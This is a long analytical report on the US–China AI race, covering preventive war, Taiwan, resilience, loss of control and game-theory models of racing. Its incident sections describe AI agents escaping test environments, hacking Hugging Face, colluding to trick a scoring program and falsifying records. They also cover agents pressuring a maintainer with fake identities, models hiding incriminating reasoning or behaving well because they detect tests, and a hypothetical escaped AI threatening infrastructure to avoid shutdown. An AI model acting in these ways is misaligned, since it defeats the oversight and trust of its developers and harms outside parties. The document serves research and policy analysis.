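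In the worked example, suppose the leader would win with probability 0.9 now but only 0.5 once the follower has AGI next year. War now is worth 9 to the leader, minus its losses from fighting. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this year and can expect about half of the remaining 9, or 5.5 altogether. It gains by fighting if those losses are below 3.5, close to the follower's threshold of 4. But the leader has the better AI, so it may expect much smaller losses. It will also have seen what AGI can do, while a follower trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast.

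The American nuclear monopoly supports this only in part. Interest in preventive war grew in Washington as the monopoly ended, but the United States never attacked. Some American strategists have suggested that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres if China is about to reach AGI first. Such a strike would be an attempt to prevent a monopoly, the case Burdette and Demelash consider less likely.

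### How much depends on belief

Governments can't observe a future shift in power, so they have to act on what they expect. Rendall and colleagues think war is currently less likely because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence, which is still theoretical, as science fiction. A government that holds this view sees a rival's AI project as ordinary business and has no reason to risk a nuclear war over it.

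The example can show how confident a follower would have to be that the leader's AI will change the military balance before fighting now became the better choice. If the balance doesn't change, the follower keeps its even chance of winning and can still threaten war next year. If war would cost it 1, fighting now is worth 4, while waiting is worth 4.5 if the balance stays the same and only 1 if it changes. Fighting is better once the follower thinks the chance of a change is above one in seven. The table repeats the calculation for more costly wars.

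| Expected cost of war to the follower | Chance of a shift above which it fights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 3.5 | 50% |
| 3.9 | 83% |
| 4 or more | It never fights |

A state that is falling behind might attack on a mere suspicion of a threat from the leader if war would do it little harm. The more harm it expects from war, the more certain of the threat it has to be, and if the leader has nuclear weapons, mild doubt may be enough to keep the peace.

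A visible intelligence explosion could remove that scepticism. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States ran such a risk to prevent a change in the balance of power. But President Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strikes that many of his advisers wanted, and he secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Even a government that takes a rival's progress seriously will probably look for an option short of war.

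So far Beijing doesn't seem to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing before it yields much advantage. If he is right, the balance of power will shift more like it does in the slow version of the example, and no single year will give China a good reason to attack. His argument is least useful for a fast intelligence explosion that both sides can see, which is the case that matters most for war.

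Clark asks whether it is wise to convince policymakers that AI could transform the world, since those who believe it are more likely to consider an attack. He doesn't think this is reason enough to keep them ignorant. Officials who dismiss powerful AI would neglect its other dangers, and they might change their minds in the middle of a crisis, when they have the least time to think.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues that contains Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Such a race would help prevent wars that begin in error, but it would make the commitment problem worse, because a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war even when both governments agree about it. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una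 carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of its research on preventive action, says that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

### The Two Moonshots exercises

RAND has tested how people with policymaking experience might reason in such a situation. RAND says that players in its Day After AGI exercises act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. According to Girven's account of the series, RAND ran 52 two-hour games over about a year, using nine scenarios. The players, who were policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders, spent more than 1,400 hours playing in total, which implies about 13 players per game.

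*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players recommend a course of action to the president.

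In the scenario, the United States first fears that it is falling behind and is then told that it may be ahead. In both turns the players had to judge claims they could not easily check. They disagreed about what AGI was, and so about how much time they had. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

Players who believed in such an advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of the advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American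 lead for an understanding with China.

Many of the proposals were peaceful. Players often favoured more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. But the tendency to bypass normal procedures is worrying. Interagency reviews and consultations with allies are slow partly because they give others a chance to point out mistakes. A government convinced that the first state to reach AGI would win might remove these checks just when a false report could lead to war.

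The exercises are only modest evidence about how a real government would behave. RAND did not assign beliefs to players at random, so people who already favoured confrontation with China may also have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. The players were advising an American president, and Chinese leaders might reason differently. No player's career or country was at risk. Still, the players' disagreements suggest that the same intelligence report could lead to very different policies depending on which advisers were present.

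### Taiwan

If fear of an AI lead contributes to a war, Taiwan is the most likely place for it to start. China claims the island, has long prepared to take it by force, and may see a war there as settling an old dispute. An unprovoked attack on data centres in Virginia would require a far greater change in Chinese policy. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

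Taiwan's chip factories give China one possible motive to attack first. A blockade or invasion would cut off most of the leader's supply of new chips, but the leader would feel the effect only gradually. If American companies had been doubling their stock of AI chips each year and then received no more, they would have about a fifth fewer chips after four months than they would otherwise have had, half as many after one year, and a quarter as many after two. The loss would badly hurt a project that needed several more years of growth, but it would hardly affect one that was four months from success, because the data centres it needed would already be running.

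War over the chips is therefore most useful to China when AI progress is slow and depends on hardware, but then China can expect to keep up and has less reason to fight. War would also cost China some of its own supply, because Taiwan's TSMC makes the Nvidia processors that Washington has licensed for sale to Chinese companies. TSMC's factory in Arizona would meanwhile keep supplying some chips to the United States. Beijing would gain much from cutting off Taiwan only if it foresaw a decisive American lead years in advance, and its experts don't seem to foresee one now.

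Even without superintelligence, Chinese leaders who intend to take Taiwan one day might also go to war early because they fear that American drones, sensors and missiles guided by better AI will soon make an invasion impossible. The Pentagon launched its Replicator drone programme largely with such a war in mind. Delays in the programme make this fear less urgent, but a sudden improvement in American forces could make Chinese leaders choose between invading now and giving up on taking Taiwan.

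A compromise over Taiwan would be hard to find. In the worked example, the leader can offer the whole stake for one year, but Washington could hardly offer China control of Taiwan for a year, because China would also get the chip factories and be better placed to keep the island. If the leader can concede nothing this year, the follower fights whenever the damage it would suffer from war is below 5, instead of 4. Smaller concessions remain possible, such as limits on American arms sales to the island, but Taiwan would have reason to fear them.

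China has strong reasons to wait. An invasion of Taiwan would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of sea, which would be extremely difficult, and other governments would probably see the preparations weeks or months ahead. The United States might intervene, with some risk of nuclear war. Many Chinese officials have also said that long-term trends favour China. A government that expects to be stronger in ten years has no motive for a preventive war, and an American lead in AI would have to be large to change that expectation.

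A war might also start without either side deciding to launch a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. One of them might not know that hackers had already broken into its networks. If Beijing then imposed a blockade to apply pressure, the United States could respond in a way that Beijing did not expect. Each government would have less reason to back down if it thought its position would be worse in the next crisis.

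### Whether resilience could replace racing and striking

A state attacks preventively because it fears what its rival will be able to do later, so it would be less tempted to attack if it expected to cope with those capabilities. This is the idea behind Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy. They reject racing in the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible for later leaders. They do not propose slowing progress towards AGI.

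The strategy would protect both the AI industry and the country's ability to resist an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Burdette and Demelash also favour spreading out and fortifying data centres if AGI depends on very large computing projects. The power plants and supply chains that these centres rely on would need similar protection.

Mazarr would extend this protection to the rest of society. His proposals include better cybersecurity, public training, faster disaster recovery, and practice in running essential services when parts of them have failed. He also wants the United States to keep enough means to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. Much of this would be useful even if AGI never arrived. RAND (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent problem, and that AI's value to a country will depend partly on how much benefit remains after accidents,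 misuse and disruption.

In the worked example, a follower that would lose 1 by fighting needed to expect about a third of the stake in each later year to choose peace. The leader's promise couldn't guarantee that share, because the leader might break it. But if the follower can keep its banks, power grid and armed forces working under attack, it may be able to hold on to that third without relying on the leader's promise. Resilience can therefore partly replace a binding promise, but it must be in place, or at least clearly on the way, before the follower expects the balance to shift.

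Resilience is hard to treat as a strategy for the United States alone, because stronger American defences would not make China any less afraid of an American lead. Chinese leaders would be calmer if China itself were more resilient. The United States therefore has some interest in China being able to protect its nuclear forces and essential services, although American planners will want to find ways around those protections. Both countries would have to accept a rival that was harder to coerce, and so give up part of what they hoped to gain by winning the race.

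Mazarr therefore also suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that Washington show by its conduct that it won't use new AI capabilities to subjugate others. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. The commitment problem applies to these promises too, since a government that would go to war to avoid decline would also break a promise for the same reason.

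Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, includes technology-sharing among the rewards that could make peace more attractive than attack. Sharing technology can be more convincing than a pledge, because the leader can't easily take back knowledge or chips it has already handed over, but it also gives away part of the lead. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help countries make binding commitments. For example, the two sides might have an AI system monitor an agreement and release payments only while both complied. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the system, and a follower would find it especially hard to check an AI built by a more advanced rival.

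Resilience seems to reduce a country's need to strike a rival more than its need to race. A country that can survive a rival's lead has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres, but it still needs good AI to find its own weaknesses and counter new weapons. Mazarr's strategy therefore includes continued investment so that the United States doesn't fall decisively behind. This is a more limited aim than dominance, and a country can achieve it from second place. However, backup generators and spare data centres would do little to protect countries against a rival with a strategic monopoly. If the leader really could remove their nuclear deterrents, the pressure to attack first would return.

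## Would the leading state stay in control of its own AI?

Even if rivals fail to deter or stop the leading state, it can exploit its lead only if it controls its AI. If it loses control, it may be the first to suffer. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the conditions that would make a lead decisive would also make a loss of control more likely.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman claim that a state's loss of control of ASI would be both more likely and more harmful if ASI brings a decisive military advantage, so the risk is much higher than if it doesn't. They take no position on how likely a state is to lose control.

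Losing control of an AI that could overwhelm China's armed forces would be more harmful than losing control of a weaker one, because such an AI could probably overwhelm America's forces too. A weaker AI that escaped might do a great deal of damage, but the state that built it would still have an army and police force able to respond.

Loss of control would be more likely partly because such an AI would have to act on its own. Its developers would have to give it goals and rely on it to pursue them. They might specify the wrong goals, or training might instil different ones. Even a harmless-looking goal can be dangerous in a very capable system, because gaining power helps achieve almost any goal.

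The leader's AI would also have to defeat rival AI systems, including those of several states acting together. Since the followers are only months behind, it could probably do this only if its capabilities improved extremely quickly. Safety methods that worked on one version might then fail on a much more capable successor, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. A race would make this worse by drawing people and chips away from safety research.

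A leader could instead extend its lead slowly and learn to control each model before building the next. But Katzke and Futerman think rivals would then keep up or interfere. In some of RAND's simulations, slow progress does bring economic dominance, but it takes so long that rivals would have plenty of time to copy, sabotage or attack the leader.

The step from speed to loss of control is the most questionable. Fast progress is dangerous only if safety research falls behind, and AI could speed up safety research too. The argument is therefore a strong reason to expect higher risk in a fast race, but we can't use it to work out whether that risk is 2 per cent or 80 per cent.

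A state could lose control of even an obedient AI if the AI obeyed the wrong people. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever directed an ASI, such as a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country and could stage a coup. They suggest that an ASI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Such principles would protect against a coup, but an AI that sometimes refuses orders is harder to distinguish from one that is out of control.

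### Could a state dominate with narrower AI?

The leader might avoid the trap by building AI that is superhuman at weapons research and weak at most other things. A program that recognises missile launchers in satellite images can't copy itself to another computer or deceive its operators. Much of the technology for finding submarines and guiding interceptors could be similarly limited.

Narrow programs would leave most of the work to people, though. Pimpale's forecast of cheaper military hardware, for example, relies on AI that can do most of an aerospace company's office work. Speeding up only a few steps leaves most of the delay in place, as in the earlier example of an eight-year weapons programme. A state that used only narrow AI would probably advance at a pace its rivals could match.

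Some narrow skills are dangerous in themselves. Hacking, for example, is the quickest way to turn a short lead into power, and it is also the skill an AI would most need to escape its developers' control.

Narrow AI therefore seems a plausible way to gain subnuclear dominance with less risk of losing control. It is a much less plausible way to disarm China, because that would take rapid progress in many fields at once.

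### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Some supporters of a race think winning it would make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to do extra safety work during the intelligence explosion, then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. A lead does help, because a state that is level with its rival has no time to spare for extra safety work.

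The lead may not help for long. Suppose again that the leader is four months ahead and that AI has tripled the speed of research. If the leader stops improving its AI for four months, and safety research also goes three times as fast, it can do safety work that would once have taken a year. That could be enough if the main problems are already solved, but far too little if the work takes decades, as Barnett and Scher of MIRI suggest it might in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The leader would also be relying on AI to do the safety research before knowing whether that AI was trustworthy.

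The leader can't use the same months for both safety and coercion. If it spends three months of a four-month lead checking its AI, it has one month left to exploit the lead. If it spends all four, the follower catches up.

Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use in their work, so slowing AI down would slow safety research as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that faster development gives researchers less time with each generation of models. If a race doubles the speed of progress, each new generation arrives in half the time, and researchers get less safety work done at every level of capability.

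Whether this is true depends on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research. If AI triples the speed of both, each generation gets as much safety work as before. If it triples the speed of capability research but only doubles that of safety research, each generation gets a third less.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research measures whether a model is dangerous. The results are of little use to a developer that can't stop when a model is found to be dangerous, and a race makes stopping harder.

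A leading developer has shown that it can pause briefly. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. Two weeks is about an eighth of the four-month American lead over China, so a pause that short takes little off that lead. The company may lose more ground to its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, its closest rival, had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down. By September, however, Anthropic's head was calling for a slowdown too.

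Rendall and colleagues also question whether a government would spend its lead on safety. They note that the Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether ASI would have the right goals. Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would not start a preventive war while the United States was building its lead.

### How much risk is worth taking?

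A simple rule gives the highest risk at which deployment makes sense. Suppose that deploying an AI brings the leader a gain of 1 if it keeps control and a loss of C if it doesn't, and let p be the chance of losing control. Deployment pays on average if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × C,

which means that p must be below 1/(1 + C). If losing control would be nine times as bad as dominance would be good, the leader should deploy only if the chance of losing control is below 10 per cent.

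This assumes that nothing bad happens if the leader waits. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which waiting is dangerous too. American leaders believe that if the United States builds an ASI, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of it. They believe that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If they think these outcomes are equally bad, they will choose to build.

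If r is the chance that waiting leads to a loss of C, the limit on p rises to (1 + rC)/(1 + C). The table gives the results.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Highest acceptable risk if waiting is safe | Highest acceptable risk if waiting has a 20% chance of an equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 9 | 10% | 28% |
| 99 | 1% | 21% |

Fear of a rival has the largest effect on how much risk a government accepts when the stakes are highest. A government that would otherwise accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe accepts a 21 per cent risk if it thinks its rival may cause an equally bad catastrophe first.

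A state with a decisive lead should have less fear of a rival getting there first, because no rival can build an equivalent system while that lead lasts. It can weigh deploying now against testing for longer. If another month of testing would cut the chance of losing control from 10 to 7 per cent and raise the chance of a rival getting there first by 1 percentage point, it should wait. The pressure to deploy early returns as rivals catch up.

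The rule is also misleading if the leader applies it only once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a later, more capable system may be unsafe even if the first AGI is safe. If the leader deploys ten systems in turn, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of escaping its control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 18 per cent. To keep the overall risk below 10 per cent, the leader would have to cut the risk from each system to about 1 per cent.

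Governments may also choose a lower value for C than everyone else would. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton as an extreme case. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk the end of mankind. A government that considers foreign domination as bad as human extinction will take much greater risks, and people in other countries will bear them too.

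### How using the lead adds to the danger

A very capable AI kept in a well-guarded laboratory would have few opportunities to do harm. But to exploit the AI, a state would have to give it access to networks, factories and weapons, which are also what it would need to resist its operators.

If the window is short, the leader would have little time to introduce this access gradually. It would have to deploy each system soon after training it, before staff had learned how the system behaves. Secrecy would make mistakes harder to notice. A military project hiding its progress from China would probably keep out most independent researchers, who might see problems that the project's staff had missed or had reason to play down.

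The leader would also have to delegate decisions to AI on a large scale. If AI does the work of millions of people, no human staff can check most of what it does. A disarming strike would be the extreme case, because nobody would have time to question the AI's decisions. Rivals would also try to deceive the leader's AI or turn it against the leader.

The leader could not rehearse such a strike realistically, so it could not observe beforehand how its AI would behave during one. An AI might follow orders in every exercise but act differently the first time it controlled real weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so a long record of good behaviour in exercises would be weak evidence of how an AI would behave in a war.

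Barnett and Scher say that an American national project could improve safety by imposing safeguards centrally and preventing dangerous models from spreading. But they rate its risk of losing control as "high", the same as for continued development by lightly regulated companies. These ratings are judgements from an institute that considers loss of control the default outcome of building ASI soon, but they suggest that replacing competing companies with a government racing against China would not solve the problem.

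### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them got out of their isolated test environments. Without anyone telling them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company investigating, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on dozens of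 Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Greenblatt reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored, so they could trick the scoring program. They were not trying to take over the world, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most already had the answer they needed and gained nothing from going further, because they were mistaken about how OpenAI scored the test.

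The kind of task seems to have mattered a great deal. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods instead. This is worrying for a state that wants to exploit a lead, because it would ask its AI to do things that may be impossible, such as finding every Chinese submarine at sea.

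The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. In a military system with many thousands of agents, a few bad instructions, perhaps supplied by an enemy, could spread in the same way.

People made mistakes too. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment (getting an AI to act as its developers intend) as of security.

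In their independent investigation, Greenblatt and his colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July, but did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the break-in went. Their findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but can't show how often agents would behave that way elsewhere.

### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour on a smaller scale later that month. It ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

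In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the person in charge, who refused to approve the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting harm. It says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that only human vigilance stopped them.

The conditions made bad behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so the agents appeared to have no legitimate way to finish them. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI can't yet say whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

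The incident is weak evidence about the products these companies sell, which run with more safeguards. It is more relevant to a government project, whose operators would want a hacking system without filters that block hacking.

### Evidence that control is improving

OpenAI later tested how much its ordinary safeguards would have helped. It found that the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into other systems more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had not used these protections in the July tests, so the attack doesn't prove that they fail.

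These results suggest that fairly ordinary precautions can prevent most such incidents, at least with today's models. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, after the event, when it knew what to look for. A 100-fold improvement may also be too small for a state that uses AI on a huge scale. If safeguards cut the share of agents that misbehave from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a government running a million agents should still expect about 100 to misbehave.

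Newer models may also be better behaved. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to stay within security boundaries and its authorised scope. If models become more obedient as they become more capable, the trap is less severe than Katzke and Futerman fear.

Astra's good results are hard to interpret, though. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that OpenAI describes the model as much harder to monitor than its predecessors. Astra can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. It also often recognises that it is being tested, which may be why it behaved well in some tests.

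The improvement also may not have lasted. Later in September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is reassuring that OpenAI found the problem in testing and acted on it, but a government that believed it had four months to defeat a rival might have deployed the model anyway.

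### From today's agents to superintelligence

All of these systems are far from superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in one another's way and misunderstood their own test. Some falsified records of their actions, but Greenblatt says the examples the investigators saw were easy to notice. People could still find out what had happened and shut the agents down.

The incidents therefore show that capable agents can cause harm nobody ordered while pursuing an ordinary goal, but not that a superintelligence would try to take power or that people could not stop it. Good results from today's safeguards are equally limited as evidence, because those safeguards rely on people, or AI systems they trust, understanding what a model is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers expect most current alignment methods to work only up to a certain level of capability,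 and themselves think decisive evidence about more capable systems will not exist until someone builds them.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a hostile superintelligence with small children trying to control an adult. The comparison is persuasive if the AI's goals conflict with ours, but whether they would is the main point in dispute.

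The leader therefore has to choose a value for p in the break-even rule without a reliable way to measure it. If dominance is worth 1 and losing control is worth −9, a government that estimates the risk at 5 per cent should deploy. If the true risk is 15 per cent, deploying would be a serious mistake, and the evidence available beforehand may not show which figure is right.

### An uncontrolled AI as a party to the conflict

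An AI that escaped from the leader's control might bargain instead of attacking if it were not yet strong enough to win. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could gain leverage by breaking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information. It could then threaten to cut off a country's electricity, for example, if anyone tried to shut it down.

The AI could also look for allies among the leading state's rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. He thinks it would prefer governments with little to lose and much to gain. Russia and North Korea seem most likely to be interested, since they have little hope of building such a system themselves.

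A government that received such an offer would have good reasons to refuse. The AI would already have betrayed one owner, and the government would probably understand it less well than its developers did. But a state that expected the leader to disarm it within weeks might accept anyway. Its r in the break-even rule would be close to 1, so almost any risk of losing control would seem acceptable. The leader would then lose its advantage without its rival stealing anything.

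Even if no government made a deal, an escaped AI could start a war by attacking a rival's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI discovered only four days later that its own agents were responsible. If the target had been the Chinese power grid during a crisis over Taiwan, China might have retaliated before the American government knew what had happened. An American denial would have been hard to believe, especially if the United States had been threatening to use the same AI against China.

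The leader might also need help from the rival it had hoped to dictate terms to. If copies of the AI were running in Chinese data centres, the United States could not switch them off without China's cooperation or an attack on Chinese territory. To get that cooperation, it would probably have to tell China what the AI could do and how to find it.

Rendall and colleagues describe a further danger that could arise before an AI is strong enough to win outright. People might fear that it will soon be too powerful to stop, while the AI predicts that they will try to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. This resembles a nuclear crisis between two states, except that the leading state would have built its opponent and might already have given the AI access to its weapons.

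## Does the shared danger of losing control slow the race or drive it?

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to test whether the danger of an escaped AI makes rival states more careful. Their models give conflicting results, though caution seems a natural response to a danger that every state shares.

### What rivals know about each other

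Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, with several teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

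A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

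The table applies the model's formulas to a race between two teams. A higher μ means that ability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| μ | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

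The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by taking fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind. Adding competitors usually increases the danger too. With μ at 2, enmity at 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 per cent.

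The model counts against the hope that spying or inspections will calm a race. But it assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, so it doesn't cover the case where the disaster is human extinction and losing only means a weaker position in the world.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the disaster to be much worse than defeat. Two states each choose whether to race towards ASI or pause to make it safe. Their choices depend on four quantities:

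- the capability gap, or how far one state is ahead in computing, research and economic size
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does as well as the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of an uncontrolled ASI, C, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

A racing state that finishes first causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, while a pausing state never does. The 15 per cent is a judgement based partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of such a catastrophe.

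Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony, C is so high that both states pause. In Preemption, C is low and both race. In Trust, each state does whatever it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

When one state is ahead, the shared danger restrains the leader first, because the leader can slow down and still be likely to win. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), and the leader would finish first nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice. By the model's formulas, the leader pauses whatever the follower does once C is above about 1, while the follower pauses only once C is above 3.7. Between those values, the follower keeps racing because doing so raises its chance of finishing first from a tenth to about a third.

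A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. Between equal rivals, on the same assumptions, a pause is stable if C is above 1.6. That threshold drops to 0.8 if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7 or if uncertainty doubles.

Roussel and colleagues think governments may be moving towards a pause because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious risk. They cite open letters from researchers, the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023, and a finding that 64 per cent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. This is fairly weak evidence about what states will do, since governments kept racing while they set up those institutes. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

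"Pause" is also a loose term here. In the model, a state that pauses can still finish first, and its ASI is then certain to be safe. This is closer to slow and perfectly careful development than to a real moratorium, in which nobody builds ASI and neither state can benefit from finishing first.

### Why greater danger might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. His model concerns two states that are already racing and must decide when to deploy an AGI. V is the value of the AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the chance that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. D is what a catastrophe would cost each state, and S is the follower's share of the gains. The payoffs are:

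Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state deploys once leading is better, which happens when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

The state may deploy even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built the AGI. Suppose that I is 1, π is 0.85, the follower gets nothing and D is 10. The state deploys once V reaches about 1.2, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 2.9. If D is 100, the state still deploys at 1.2, but the expected value is positive only above 18.8. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". It widens as D increases, because D raises the V needed for a positive expected value but doesn't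 change the V at which the state deploys.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason not to start one. In the AGI race he describes, a state that refrains only leaves the decision to its rival.

Danger can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the chances a state gives its own AGI and its rival's of being safe. For example, American leaders might think that an American AGI had a 90 per cent chance of being safe and a Chinese one 80 per cent. If D were 10, the premium would be 1. Chinese leaders could believe the reverse just as sincerely. The more each side feared a catastrophe, the sooner it would deploy.

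Tan's argument depends on comparing deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same risk. That comparison is reasonable for the last weeks of a close race, but it leaves out the case in which both states wait. Tan also assumes that the winner gains complete dominance, so that S is close to zero. A follower with a secure nuclear deterrent would keep much more than that.

### One example with two answers

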